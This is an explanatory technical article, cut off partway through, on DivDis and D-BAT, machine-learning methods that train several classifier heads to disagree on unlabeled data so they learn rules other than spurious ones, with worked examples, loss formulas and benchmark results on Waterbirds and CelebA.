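# Training classifiers to disagree on unlabeled data: DivDis, D-BAT and their successors

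## Why train several heads to disagree?

DivDis and D-BAT are 2022 methods for training a classifier when more than one rule fits the labeled data. Ordinary training produces one model and doesn't reveal the other rules that fit equally well. DivDis and D-BAT instead train several models to fit the labeled examples, with a penalty that pushes them to give different answers on a separate set of unlabeled inputs. If this works, each model learns a different rule, and a person with a little extra information can choose among them.

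*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), the paper that introduced DivDis, uses cows and camels to illustrate the problem. A network is trained to tell the two animals apart, but its training photographs show cows only on grass and camels only on sand. It could learn to recognize the animals, or it could learn to use only the background, labeling grass "cow" and sand "camel". Both rules get every photograph right, so accuracy on such photographs cannot show which one the network has learned. One labeled picture of a cow on sand is enough to distinguish them.

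The labeled photographs are the *source data*. The *target distribution* is the distribution of inputs on which the designer will test or use the classifier, and it may well include cows on sand. The animal rule is the *intended rule*, and the background rule is a *spurious rule*, which fits the source data but fails elsewhere. Here the spurious rule predicts every source label correctly, which is called a *complete correlation*. Such data are *underspecified* because they don't determine which rule to choose.

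The same thing happens outside toy examples. Lee and colleagues point to a chest X-ray dataset in which many patients with pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, have a thin drain in the chest to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain, and it then does worse on untreated patients, the ones a hospital would want it for.

### The near-optimal set

Standard training is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM). Out of all the functions that a network can represent, a family $\mathcal{F}$, an optimizer looks for one with the smallest average loss on the source data. Usually many functions do almost equally well, and Lee and colleagues collect them in a near-optimal set:

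$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : L_S(f) \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

Here $L_S(f)$ is the source risk, the expected loss of $f$ on the distribution that produced the source data, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. The set contains every function that generalizes well to new source examples. In the cow and camel case, it contains both the animal rule and the background rule, even at $\varepsilon = 0$.

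Held-out source data cannot separate the members of this set. Suppose $f$ and $g$ both belong to it, and risk is the share of wrong answers, so each is wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of source inputs. Wherever they differ, at least one of them is wrong, so they differ on at most $2\varepsilon$ of source inputs. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the expected number of differences among 1,000 held-out source examples is at most 20. With $\varepsilon = 0$, there are none. The held-out examples may still show that $f$ errs slightly less often than $g$, but they contain no information about cows on sand, where $f$ and $g$ may differ every time. Cross-validation has the same limit because it also estimates source risk.

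AI safety researchers worry about the same ambiguity in goals. If a training signal fits both the intended goal and some other goal, good performance on that signal does not show which one the system has learned.

### Simplicity bias

The definition of ERM gives no reason to prefer one member of the near-optimal set to another, but networks trained by gradient descent, which adjusts their weights step by step, tend to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label. This tendency is called *simplicity bias*.

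*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as simpler the fewer straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. The researchers built data with 50 features, each of which predicted the label perfectly on its own. One feature needed only a single straight cut. Along each of the other 49, the two classes alternated in five bands, so a boundary needed four pieces. After training, the researchers scrambled features by swapping in values from other examples. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the network's ability to rank one class above the other to chance. Scrambling all 49 others left it perfect, which showed that the network had ignored them even though each was fully predictive.

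They found the same with images. Each image showed a handwritten digit above a photograph, either a zero above a car or a one above a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy and used only the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% from the photographs alone. In a further test, noise limited the simple feature to at most 95% accuracy, while every complex feature allowed 100%. The networks still used the simple feature and reached only about 95%.

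Shah and colleagues found all of this in data they designed for the purpose, and they conjecture that it extends to ordinary datasets. The extension also assumes that spurious features tend to be the simple ones. That is plausible for a background of grass or sand, but nobody can measure simplicity there by counting the straight pieces in a boundary between cows and camels. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) start from the conjecture in *Agree to Disagree*, which introduced D-BAT. They reason that an ERM model will probably learn the simplest rule available, so a designer who wants a different rule has to train for it explicitly.

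### Waterbirds and CelebA

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from two image benchmarks that *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) set up to study spurious rules. In both, a label and a second attribute divide the images into four groups.

Waterbirds consists of birds cut out of photographs in the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset and pasted onto backgrounds from a dataset of places. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background. In the validation and test sets, each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds, so there are enough images to measure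 performance on the combinations that are rare in training.

CelebA is an existing collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, with 40 annotated attributes for each. Sagawa and colleagues took blond hair as the label and gender as the spurious attribute, and kept the official splits. *Mind the GAP* (2024), a later paper on group robustness, lists the sizes of all the groups:

| Benchmark | Group | Training | Validation | Test |
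|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA | Women, not blond | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Men, not blond | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Women, blond | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
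| CelebA | Men, blond | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

The Waterbirds counts in the appendix of the DivDis paper differ from those in the table. The appendix lists 3,498 images of waterbirds on water and 1,057 of landbirds on land, and in the rare groups, 184 of waterbirds on land and 56 of landbirds on water. The waterbird and landbird counts are swapped within each pair. The 95% split holds either way, but Sagawa and colleagues state that the smallest group is waterbirds on land, with 56 images, and the training counts in *ExMap* (2024) also match the table. The swap doesn't change which images are in the rare groups. *Just Train Twice* (2021), whose dataset description follows the original splits, names waterbirds on land and landbirds on water as the two minority groups, and so do Lee and colleagues.

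Waterbirds also has known label errors. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) cites a 2022 finding by Asgari and colleagues that three species labeled as waterbirds should be labeled as landbirds. A classifier that identified every bird correctly would therefore score below 100% on the official labels.

The usual score on both benchmarks is *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy on any of the four groups. Average accuracy can hide poor performance on a rare group. Sagawa and colleagues trained an ERM network on Waterbirds that reached 97.3% average test accuracy and 60.0% on its worst group. Their average weights each group by its share of the training set, so waterbirds on land count for little more than 1% of it. On CelebA the two figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Both networks had fit practically every training image,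 including those in the rare groups. They had learned the rare images one by one without learning the intended rule well enough to apply it to new images from those groups.

In Waterbirds the background alone predicts 95% of the training labels, but in CelebA gender alone predicts hair color badly. The rule "women are blond, men are not" gets about 45% of the training images wrong, because the largest group is women who are not blond. Gender is mainly useful for predicting that men are not blond, since about 2% of the men in the training set are blond, against 24% of the women. A network that treats a male face as evidence against blond hair therefore gains a little accuracy on average but does worse on blond men. The score for blond men is also based on only 180 test images. In a later comparison with more tuning, Sagawa and colleagues put ERM at 47.8%, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points.

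The correlation is incomplete in both benchmarks. The 240 exceptions in the Waterbirds training set give the background rule a source risk of 5%, which puts it outside the near-optimal set for any $\varepsilon$ below that. Some methods exploit the exceptions by giving them more weight. Group DRO, for example, minimizes the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. Sagawa and colleagues took this method from earlier work, applied it to large neural networks with strong regularization, and reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Group DRO requires a group label for every training image, and the training set must contain exceptions.

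Lee and colleagues removed the exceptions in their "-CC" (complete correlation) versions of the datasets, where the source data keep only the majority groups. Waterbirds-CC has 4,555 training images, and in every one the background and the bird point to the same label, so reweighting has no exceptions to upweight. For the unlabeled set, on which the heads should disagree, they use the original validation images without the labels. The bird and the background do not match in half of these images, a larger share than a designer could count on in practice.

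CelebA-CC is a different task from CelebA, so scores on the two are not directly comparable. Lee and colleagues made four versions of it from other pairs of attributes, none of which includes hair color or gender. The labels, with their spurious attributes in parentheses, are a slightly open mouth (lipstick), attractiveness (smiling), wavy hair (high cheekbones) and heavy makeup (big lips). They also made a -CC version of MultiNLI, a text benchmark in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In MultiNLI, words such as "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction.

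### Why different random seeds are not enough

An ordinary ensemble trains several networks from different random weights and averages their predictions. This does not guarantee that the networks learn different rules, because only their starting points differ. They all minimize the same loss with the same optimizer, and so have the same bias.

Shah and colleagues tried such ensembles on their synthetic data. Averaging helped somewhat, but the ensemble still relied only on the simplest feature. They suggest that ensembles gain accuracy in practice by combining several simple, noisy cues, such as color and texture, without using complex ones such as shape.

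Lee and colleagues trained sets of two, three and five functions on a toy task with three input coordinates, once independently and once with DivDis, which pushes the functions to disagree. For each function, they measured how strongly its predictions correlated with each coordinate and scaled the three correlations to sum to one. They then plotted the result as a point in a triangle, where a function that uses only one coordinate sits at a corner. The DivDis functions lay much nearer the corners than the independently trained ones, which all used a roughly equal mix of the three coordinates.

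Every member here blends all the features, whereas in the failure that Shah and colleagues describe, every member picks one feature and ignores the rest. The two results are compatible because what is simple differs between the tasks. In the two-dimensional task on which Lee and colleagues based this one, the source points fill two opposite quadrants, so either coordinate predicts the label and neither is simpler than the other. They describe the diagonal line, which uses both coordinates equally, as the simplest solution and the one that existing methods learn. In both experiments, the members of a plain ensemble resemble one another, and which rule they share depends on the data. The toy result shows a handful of functions in three dimensions, so it would be weak evidence on its own.

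On Waterbirds-CC, an ensemble of two independently trained networks reached 34.8% worst-group accuracy, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. When Lee and colleagues used labeled target images to pick the better of two such networks, the score was 36.0%, a difference within the noise. Extra labels are of little use for choosing between two networks that have learned nearly the same thing.

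### The shared objective

DivDis and D-BAT therefore build the difference between models into the loss. In DivDis the models are *heads*, output layers on top of one shared network. D-BAT trains separate networks, but the word can cover these as well where the distinction does not matter. For heads $f_1, \dots, f_K$, source data $S$ and unlabeled set $U$, both methods follow one pattern:

$$\min_{f_1,\dots,f_K} \; \sum_{i} L_S(f_i) \; + \; \lambda \sum_{i<j} D_U(f_i, f_j)$$

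The first sum is the ordinary source loss of each head, and it keeps every head in or near the near-optimal set. The second sum contains the *disagreement loss* $D_U$, which falls as two heads' predictions on the unlabeled set become more different. The weight $\lambda$ controls the strength of this term, and at $\lambda = 0$ nothing in the objective pushes the heads to differ. DivDis trains all its heads together and uses the mutual information between their predictions as $D_U$. D-BAT trains models one after another and penalizes each new one for agreeing with those before it.

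Two heads with source risk $\varepsilon$ can differ on at most a fraction $2\varepsilon$ of source inputs, so the disagreement has to come from $U$. The unlabeled set also makes the problem manageable. The near-optimal set may be infinite, but Lee and colleagues treat two of its members as equivalent if they give the same prediction on every input in $U$, which leaves only finite lists of predictions to compare.

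In the cow and camel example, both heads must answer "cow" for a cow on grass. The second sum is lower when they disagree on unlabeled pictures of cows on sand and camels on grass. They can do both if one head classifies by the animal and the other by the background. But the formula doesn't require that solution, and a head that fits the source data can also lower the second sum with answers on the unlabeled pictures that follow no sensible rule.

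## How does DivDis train its heads?

In a DivDis network, the shared layers turn an image into a list of numbers, its features, and each head computes its own label probabilities from them. Each head is only a linear classifier, as Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, so extra heads add very few parameters. In a small network that Lee and colleagues trained on image collages, going from two heads to four raised the total from 3,428 to 3,496.

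DivDis does not assign the intended rule to any head in advance. It trains the shared layers along with the heads. This matters because a linear head can use the background or the animal only if the shared layers supply features that describe it.

Each training step uses a batch of labeled source images and a batch of unlabeled images. On the source batch, each head's loss is ordinary cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the head gives to the correct label, averaged over the batch. The loss on an image is 0.11 when that probability is 90% and 0.69 when it is 50%.

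### Mutual information on a batch

On the unlabeled batch, DivDis penalizes each pair of heads for the mutual information between their predictions. For heads $f_i$ and $f_j$ it is

$$I(f_i, f_j) = \sum_{a}\sum_{b} p_{ij}(a,b)\,\ln \frac{p_{ij}(a,b)}{p_i(a)\,p_j(b)}$$

where $a$ and $b$ run over the possible labels. The joint probability $p_{ij}(a,b)$ is how often head $i$ predicts $a$ while head $j$ predicts $b$. The marginal probability $p_i(a)$ is how often head $i$ predicts $a$ at all. If the heads were independent, the joint probability would equal the product in the denominator, every logarithm would be zero, and so would the sum. Any dependence makes the sum positive. In the language of information theory, the formula is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the joint distribution and the product of the marginals.

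DivDis estimates these probabilities by averaging over the $B$ images in the batch:

$$p_i(a) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{x} f_i(a \mid x), \qquad p_{ij}(a,b) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{x} f_i(a \mid x)\, f_j(b \mid x)$$

Here $f_i(a \mid x)$ is the probability that head $i$ gives to label $a$ on image $x$. Suppose the first head gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 on an image and the second gives it 0.2. The image then contributes 0.18 to the (cow, cow) entry, 0.72 to (cow, camel), 0.02 to (camel, cow) and 0.08 to (camel, camel). The averages use probabilities instead of hard predictions, so they change smoothly with the network's weights and gradient descent can reduce the loss.

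The loss is computed over the whole batch and can't be split into a separate loss for each image. With only one image in the batch, the joint probabilities equal the products of the marginals, so the mutual information is zero whatever the heads predict. This causes trouble when a batch doesn't fit in memory. The usual remedy, splitting the batch into small pieces and adding up their gradients, gives the wrong gradient here. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, describe a workaround that computes the outputs for the whole batch without gradients, then recomputes one piece at a time with gradients and replaces that piece's old outputs with the new ones before calculating the loss.

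Small batches also make the estimate noisy. Two confident, independent heads will still show some dependence by chance, on average about $1/(2B)$ for a two-label problem with batch size $B$. Daniels and colleagues used unlabeled batches of 64 images, which gives about 0.008. This is small compared with the differences in the example below.

### Four images worked through

Suppose the labeled data contain only cows on grass and camels on sand, while the unlabeled data contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. One head classifies by the animal and another by the background, and each assigns probability 1 to its predicted class for every image.

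The two heads give the pairs (cow, cow), (cow, camel), (camel, cow) and (camel, camel), once each. Every joint probability is therefore 1/4. Each head predicts "cow" half the time, so every product of marginals is also 1/4, and the mutual information is

$$4 \times \tfrac{1}{4}\ln\frac{1/4}{1/4} = 0$$

Knowing the animal head's answer tells nothing about the background head's answer. Now replace the background head with a copy of the animal head. Only two pairs occur, (cow, cow) and (camel, camel), each with probability 1/2, and

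$$2 \times \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1/2}{1/4} = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

This is the highest possible value with two labels. A head that always answers the opposite of the animal head gives the same value, because the two heads produce the pairs (cow, camel) and (camel, cow), again with probability 1/2 each.

Lee and colleagues chose independence over plain disagreement because a head can disagree with another just by reversing its answers. If one head classifies images by the animal and a second always gives the opposite answer, the two disagree on every unlabeled image and would get the best possible score from a loss that counted disagreements. Yet both use the same feature. DivDis instead minimizes the mutual information between heads, and this pair gets the worst score under that loss. Pagliardini and colleagues object to mutual information, and D-BAT uses plain disagreement.

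The source labels weaken the argument in this example because they already rule out a head that always gives the opposite answer. Such a head would label a cow on grass as a camel, which would make its cross-entropy on the source data very high. A head could reverse its answers on the unlabeled images without raising this loss only if the network could tell those images from source images, or if the unlabeled set contained no images like the labeled ones.

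Independence has another advantage, though, even among heads that fit the labels perfectly. Exactly four rules for classifying these images make no mistakes on the source data. One uses only the animal and another uses only the background. The third predicts "cow" if either the animal or the background indicates a cow, and the fourth does so only if both do.

| Image | Animal | Background | Cow if either | Cow if both |
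|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | cow | cow | cow | cow |
| Cow on sand | cow | camel | cow | camel |
| Camel on grass | camel | cow | cow | camel |
| Camel on sand | camel | camel | camel | camel |

The same calculation gives the mutual information of every pair:

| Pair of heads | Images on which they differ | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Animal and background | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Cow if either and cow if both | 2 of 4 | 0.08 |
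| Animal or background, with one of the combined rules | 1 of 4 | 0.22 |
| Two copies of a combined rule | 0 of 4 | 0.56 |
| Two copies of the animal or background rule | 0 of 4 | 0.69 |

The two combined rules differ on as many images as the animal and background rules do, so counting disagreements cannot distinguish the two pairs. Mutual information can, because it is zero only for the animal and background rules, the pair a designer would want. The gap is only 0.08, but a third term in the loss widens it.

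The zero also depends on the four images being equally common. Daniels and colleagues prove that two correct rules minimize the DivDis loss only if they are independent on the unlabeled set.

### The prior on label frequencies

Lee and colleagues write that independent predictions imply disagreement. That is true only if neither head gives one answer all the time. Two heads that say "cow" to every unlabeled image agree completely, but their mutual information is zero because neither answer varies. To discourage this collapse to one label, Lee and colleagues add an optional regularizer, a penalty on how far each head's overall label frequencies depart from a chosen prior $\pi$:

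$$D_{KL}(p_i \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_a p_i(a)\,\ln\frac{p_i(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

With a prior of half cows and half camels, a head that always predicts "cow" has a penalty of 0.69, while the animal and background heads each have a penalty of zero. One combined rule predicts "cow" for three images in four and the other for one in four, and each has a penalty of 0.13. The regularizer therefore also favors the animal and background pair.

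Lee and colleagues suggest using the label frequencies of the source data as the prior if the designer expects the target distribution to have similar ones, and Benoit and colleagues describe this as the usual choice. Besides affecting collapse, the prior can make the regularizer favor one rule over another. In Waterbirds-CC, waterbirds appear in 23% of the source images and 22% of the unlabeled images, but half of the unlabeled images have a water background. With the source frequencies as the prior, a head that followed the background perfectly would predict "waterbird" for half the unlabeled images and incur a penalty of 0.17, whereas one that identified the birds perfectly would incur almost none. The regularizer therefore favors the intended rule on this benchmark.

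Lee and colleagues ran DivDis with and without the regularizer on six completely correlated tasks. The regularizer raised worst-group accuracy by about 4 to 6 points on four of them, for example from 77.5% to 82.4% on Waterbirds-CC. On two of the four CelebA-CC tasks, it lowered accuracy by less than a point. The gains are modest compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 4.7 points for Waterbirds-CC without the regularizer.

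Lee and colleagues also varied the prior on Waterbirds and report that DivDis is not very sensitive to it. Even a prior of 0.1 gave close to 80% worst-group accuracy. If 0.1 is the assumed share of waterbirds, it is not very far from the true share, so this result is little evidence of how DivDis would perform with a badly wrong prior.

Neither unlabeled term directly rewards confident predictions, a criticism of DivDis that Daniels and colleagues link to its weaker results on realistic datasets. Two heads that gave "cow" a probability of 50% on every unlabeled image would have zero mutual information and match an even prior exactly. The source loss makes this hard where unlabeled images resemble labeled ones. Suppose both heads are certain about the cow on grass and the camel on sand, but give 50% on the other two images. Their mutual information is then 0.13, which is worse than the zero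 achieved when one head classifies by animal and the other by background. Confidence therefore still lowers the loss in the balanced example, but only because half of the unlabeled images look like the source data.

### The full objective and its cost

With $K$ heads, Lee and colleagues minimize

$$\sum_i L_S(f_i) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(f_i, f_j) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{KL}(p_i \,\|\, \pi)$$

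The weight $\lambda_1$ controls how strongly training pushes the heads toward independent predictions, and $\lambda_2$ controls how closely those predictions must follow the prior. The objective does not include the tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the near-optimal set. A head can therefore lose some source accuracy if its predictions become sufficiently independent, and the weights determine how much loss is acceptable for a given gain in independence.

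Lee and colleagues used $\lambda_1 = 10$ for most of their tasks, including Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, but 1,000 for the text task MultiNLI-CC. When Daniels and colleagues retuned DivDis for their own comparison, they also needed a much larger weight for text, with 64 on a two-label version of MultiNLI-CC and 1.5 to 6 on their image tasks. So a weight that works on one dataset may be far too large or too small for another.

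The scale of $\lambda_1$ also depends on the implementation. As written, the sum over $i \neq j$ counts each pair of heads twice. The code in Lee and colleagues' appendix counts each pair once and then divides by $K^2$, so for two heads it returns a quarter of their mutual information. With $\lambda_1 = 10$, two identical heads incur a penalty of 13.9 under the formula and 1.7 under the code. Using the formula with the published weight may therefore push the heads apart eight times as hard as the original experiments did. According to the paper's code repository, *DivDis* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), those experiments all share one implementation of the loss.

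A DivDis training step takes about twice as much time and memory as an ordinary one, because the network processes an unlabeled batch as well as a labeled one. Computing the mutual information adds little, since even 20 heads make only 190 pairs, each with a two-by-two table of probabilities when there are two labels. Lee and colleagues note that smaller batches reduce both time and memory, although they also make the estimates noisier.

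### The two-dimensional task

Lee and colleagues first tried the method on points in a square, where they could see what each head had learned. The labeled points fill two opposite quadrants, with class 0 at the upper left and class 1 at the lower right. The unlabeled points cover all four quadrants evenly. The intended rule separates left from right, but separating top from bottom fits the labels just as well. Horizontal position corresponds to the animal in the cow and camel example, and vertical position corresponds to the background.

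With two heads and both weights at 10, training went through two phases. Until about step 100, the cross-entropy fell while the mutual information rose, as one would expect when two heads become confident about the same rule. The heads had similar boundaries in this phase, close to the one that ordinary training finds. In the second phase, both losses fell, and the boundaries separated until each head used a different coordinate. According to the figure's caption, both losses come from source data. But the falling mutual information curve must come from the unlabeled points, because two heads that fit balanced source labels have mutual information near $\ln 2$ on source data.

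On their project page, Lee and colleagues describe the loss as a repulsive force between functions, which makes the two heads differ as much as the labels allow. Benoit and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers on the same task. They train the heads one after the other and assume that the first has learned to separate top from bottom. If the unlabeled points are balanced across the quadrants, the second head that minimizes the DivDis loss is exactly the intended left-right rule.

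Lee and colleagues then trained 20 linear heads, which together spanned the whole range of linear boundaries that fit the labels, including the diagonal that ordinary training prefers. Twenty heads cannot all be independent here. If two heads already lie on the axes and a third copies one of them, the third has a mutual information of 0.69 with that head and zero with the other. On the diagonal, it has 0.13 with each, and the sum of 0.26 is the lowest for any linear boundary that passes through the center and fits the labels. Further heads also lower the loss by spreading out in the gaps. They cover the range more densely, but most of them mix the two coordinates instead of isolating one.

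In a harder variant, Lee and colleagues added noise to the horizontal positions of the labeled points, so the intended left-right rule could no longer fit every label, but the top-bottom rule still could. One head learned the left-right boundary anyway, because the penalty for dependence between heads outweighed the small loss in source accuracy. DivDis can therefore learn a rule that ordinary training would miss.

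### When only one rule fits

Lee and colleagues state that DivDis's heads will not learn diverse functions if only one function can achieve a low training loss.

The objective can also favor making one head useless over keeping two good copies of that one function. Suppose two labels are equally common and the heads treat unlabeled images just as they treat source images. Two perfect copies have no source loss, but with $\lambda_1 = 10$ they incur a mutual information penalty of 1.7, even under the printed code. If one head keeps the correct rule and the other assigns each label 50% probability on every image, the source loss is 0.69 and the mutual information is zero, so the total is lower. With $\lambda_1$ below about 4 on the same scale, the two copies would have the lower total.

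## How does D-BAT train a second model against the first?

D-BAT, short for Diversity-By-disAgreement Training, starts from a model trained in the ordinary way. Pagliardini and colleagues can't measure this model's error on new, unlabeled inputs, but they can bound it by comparing the model with other functions that fit the source data. D-BAT then trains a second model to fit the source data while differing as much as possible from the first.

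### Bounding an unknown error

Let $f_1$ be the first model, let $U$ be the unlabeled inputs, drawn here from the target distribution, and let $g$ be their correct labeling. Let $d_U(f_1, f)$ be the share of inputs in $U$ on which $f_1$ and another function $f$ disagree. The first model's error on $U$ is $d_U(f_1, g)$, and calculating it requires knowing $g$.

Pagliardini and colleagues assume that some function $f^*$ is optimal on both the source distribution and the new inputs. If $\mathcal{F}_S^*$ is the set of functions with the lowest possible source loss, then

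$$d_U(f_1, g) \;=\; d_U(f_1, f^*) \;\le\; \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}_S^*} d_U(f_1, f)$$

The equality holds because $f^*$ is optimal on the new inputs, so it gives the same answers there as $g$. The inequality holds because $f^*$ is also optimal on the source distribution, so it belongs to $\mathcal{F}_S^*$ and its disagreement with $f_1$ can't exceed the largest disagreement in that set. The right-hand side contains no target labels.

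Suppose that $f_1$ classifies cows and camels by the background, and that $U$ is the balanced set of four images from the DivDis example. Among the rules that fit the source labels, the animal rule disagrees with $f_1$ the most, on two of the four images. So $f_1$ is wrong on at most half of the unlabeled images, and on exactly half if the animal rule is correct.

The argument fails if no function is optimal on both distributions. For example, two hospitals might use different thresholds for calling tissue diseased. A model that fits one hospital's labels could then have an error rate above the bound at the other.

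The bound can also be uninformative when the source data and the unlabeled set don't overlap. Pagliardini and colleagues let the family of functions include every possible labeling, so one of these functions reproduces all the source labels and reverses $f_1$'s answer on every unlabeled input, which makes the bound 100%. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) apply the same idea to estimating a classifier's error, but avoid this problem by considering only linear functions of the trained network's features or outputs. They argue that the correct labeling is never the worst case, because a classifier would then score exactly 0% on new data. They assume that some function in the restricted set disagrees with the classifier at least as much as the correct labeling does.

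D-BAT has no explicit restriction of this kind. Pagliardini and colleagues expect the second network to find one of the simplest functions that fit the source data and disagree with the first model, so they still rely on simplicity bias to rule out arbitrary reversals.

### What a second model adds

The bound concerns the first model's error and does not show that the function farthest from $f_1$ is a good classifier. Pagliardini and colleagues train that function because they want a set of models spread widely over $\mathcal{F}_S^*$, so that one of them is close to the correct labeling, whatever it turns out to be.

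Their formula for this aim is

$$\min_{f \in \{f_1, f_2\}} \; \max_{f' \in \mathcal{F}_S^*} d_U(f, f')$$

Taken literally, the expression does not capture the benefit of a second model, because it finds the worst case for each model separately and keeps the smaller one. The worst case for $f_1$ is its disagreement with $f_2$, and $f_2$ disagrees with $f_1$ just as much, so adding $f_2$ can never lower the result. Reversing the order of the minimum and maximum gives what seems to be the intended quantity, the worst-case distance from the correct labeling to the nearer of the two models.

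In the cow and camel example, the background model alone has a worst-case error of 50%. With the animal model as well, the worst case is that the correct rule combines animal and background. Any such rule differs from each model on one image in four, so the better model is wrong on at most 25% of the images, though someone still has to work out which model is better.

### From a constraint to a penalty

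The second model should maximize $d_U(f_1, f_2)$ subject to the constraint that it belongs to $\mathcal{F}_S^*$. Gradient descent can't do this directly, since the share of differing answers changes in jumps and the constraint is hard to impose on a network. Pagliardini and colleagues make two changes. They minimize a smooth measure of agreement, $A_U$, instead of maximizing disagreement, and they replace the constraint with the ordinary source loss:

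$$\min_{f_2} \; L_S(f_2) + \alpha\, A_U(f_1, f_2)$$

The weight $\alpha$ plays the same role as $\lambda$ in the shared objective. As in DivDis, the second model can now be somewhat less accurate on the source data in exchange for more disagreement.

### The agreement loss

For two classes, the loss on one unlabeled input is

$$A = -\ln\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two models' probabilities for each class. Imagine drawing one label from each model's distribution, independently of the other. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the two labels differ. If the first model gives class 1 a probability of 0.9, the loss depends on the second model as follows:

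| Second model's probability for class 1 | Probability that the labels differ | Agreement loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 0.0 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

If the first model assigns probability 1 to class 1, the formula reduces to $-\ln p_2(0)$, which is the cross-entropy loss for an input labeled 0. The second model then trains on the real labels for the source data and on the reverse of the first model's predictions for the unlabeled set. If the first model assigns 50% to each class, the loss is 0.69 whatever the second model predicts, so that input has no effect on its training.

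Rosenfeld and Garg found that D-BAT's loss produced much more disagreement than the more obvious choice of maximizing the second model's cross-entropy against the first model's answers. That alternative comes from a 2020 paper by Chuang and colleagues. A possible reason is the difference in gradients. Maximizing cross-entropy changes the second model least on inputs where it confidently agrees with the first and most where it already disagrees, whereas D-BAT's loss changes it most where the models still agree.

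The weight $\alpha$ also affects how well the second network fits the source data. Suppose an input is equally common in the source data and the unlabeled set, and the first model is certain of its correct label. The source loss favors that label, while the agreement loss favors the other one. If the second network's output for this input could be set freely, the total loss would be lowest when the correct label had a probability of $1/(1+\alpha)$, which is 50% for $\alpha = 1$ and 91% for $\alpha = 0.1$. A small $\alpha$ therefore comes close to the original constraint, while a large one can force errors where the first model was right.

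### More than two classes

With more than two classes, Pagliardini and colleagues keep the first model's predicted class and group all the others together. Suppose the first model gives cow, camel and horse probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The first model then gives "cow" 0.7 and "not cow" 0.3, and the second gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The two-class formula gives a probability of 0.62 that the models' answers differ, and a loss of 0.48. Pagliardini and colleagues report that grouping by the second model's predicted class also worked well.

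Rosenfeld and Garg criticize this loss because it can be small even when the two models predict the same class. Office-Home, one of the image datasets used to test D-BAT, has 65 classes. If the second model gives the first model's class a probability of 2% and divides the rest evenly, every other class gets about 1.5%, so the two models still predict the same class. If the first model is confident, the loss is only 0.02. They propose a loss that compares the second model's raw score for the first model's class with its average score for the other classes. Before rescaling, their loss is at least 0.69 whenever the two models predict the same class.

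With more than two classes, a model can minimize their replacement perfectly without reaching the greatest possible *disagreement discrepancy*, according to Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*. This discrepancy is the amount of disagreement on new inputs minus the amount on source inputs. Marchant and colleagues propose $-\ln(1 - p_2(y))$ instead, where $y$ is the first model's predicted class. They prove that minimizing this loss together with cross-entropy on the source data does lead to the maximum, given unlimited data and no restriction on the functions.

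Rosenfeld and Garg present their loss as new and write that D-BAT's loss lacks the guarantee they prove for theirs. But when the first model is fully confident and the groups follow its predicted class, D-BAT's loss equals $-\ln(1 - p_2(y))$, so their proof covers it in that case. The expression they give for D-BAT's loss in their comparison simplifies to the same formula.

The experiments also conflict. Rosenfeld and Garg found that their loss achieved a slightly larger discrepancy on average than D-BAT's. When Marchant and colleagues repeated the experiments with $-\ln(1 - p_2(y))$, it matched or beat Rosenfeld and Garg's loss in almost 80% of 130 combinations of dataset shift and model. The choice of loss matters only with three or more classes, because the formulas are equivalent with two. The proof also covers only how much the models disagree. A second model can disagree as much as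 possible without having learned the intended rule.

### Training one model after another

D-BAT first trains $f_1$ by ERM and then keeps it fixed. It trains a second network from random weights, using both labeled source inputs and unlabeled inputs at each step. A third model would train against the first two, with the agreement loss averaged over both. The published pseudocode for larger ensembles numbers the models from zero and divides the loss for model $m$ by $m-1$, which would divide by zero for the second model. The divisor should be $m$, the number of earlier models.

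Nothing in the bound requires this order. The same argument applies to the error of $f_2$, and Pagliardini and colleagues first derived an objective that trains both models together:

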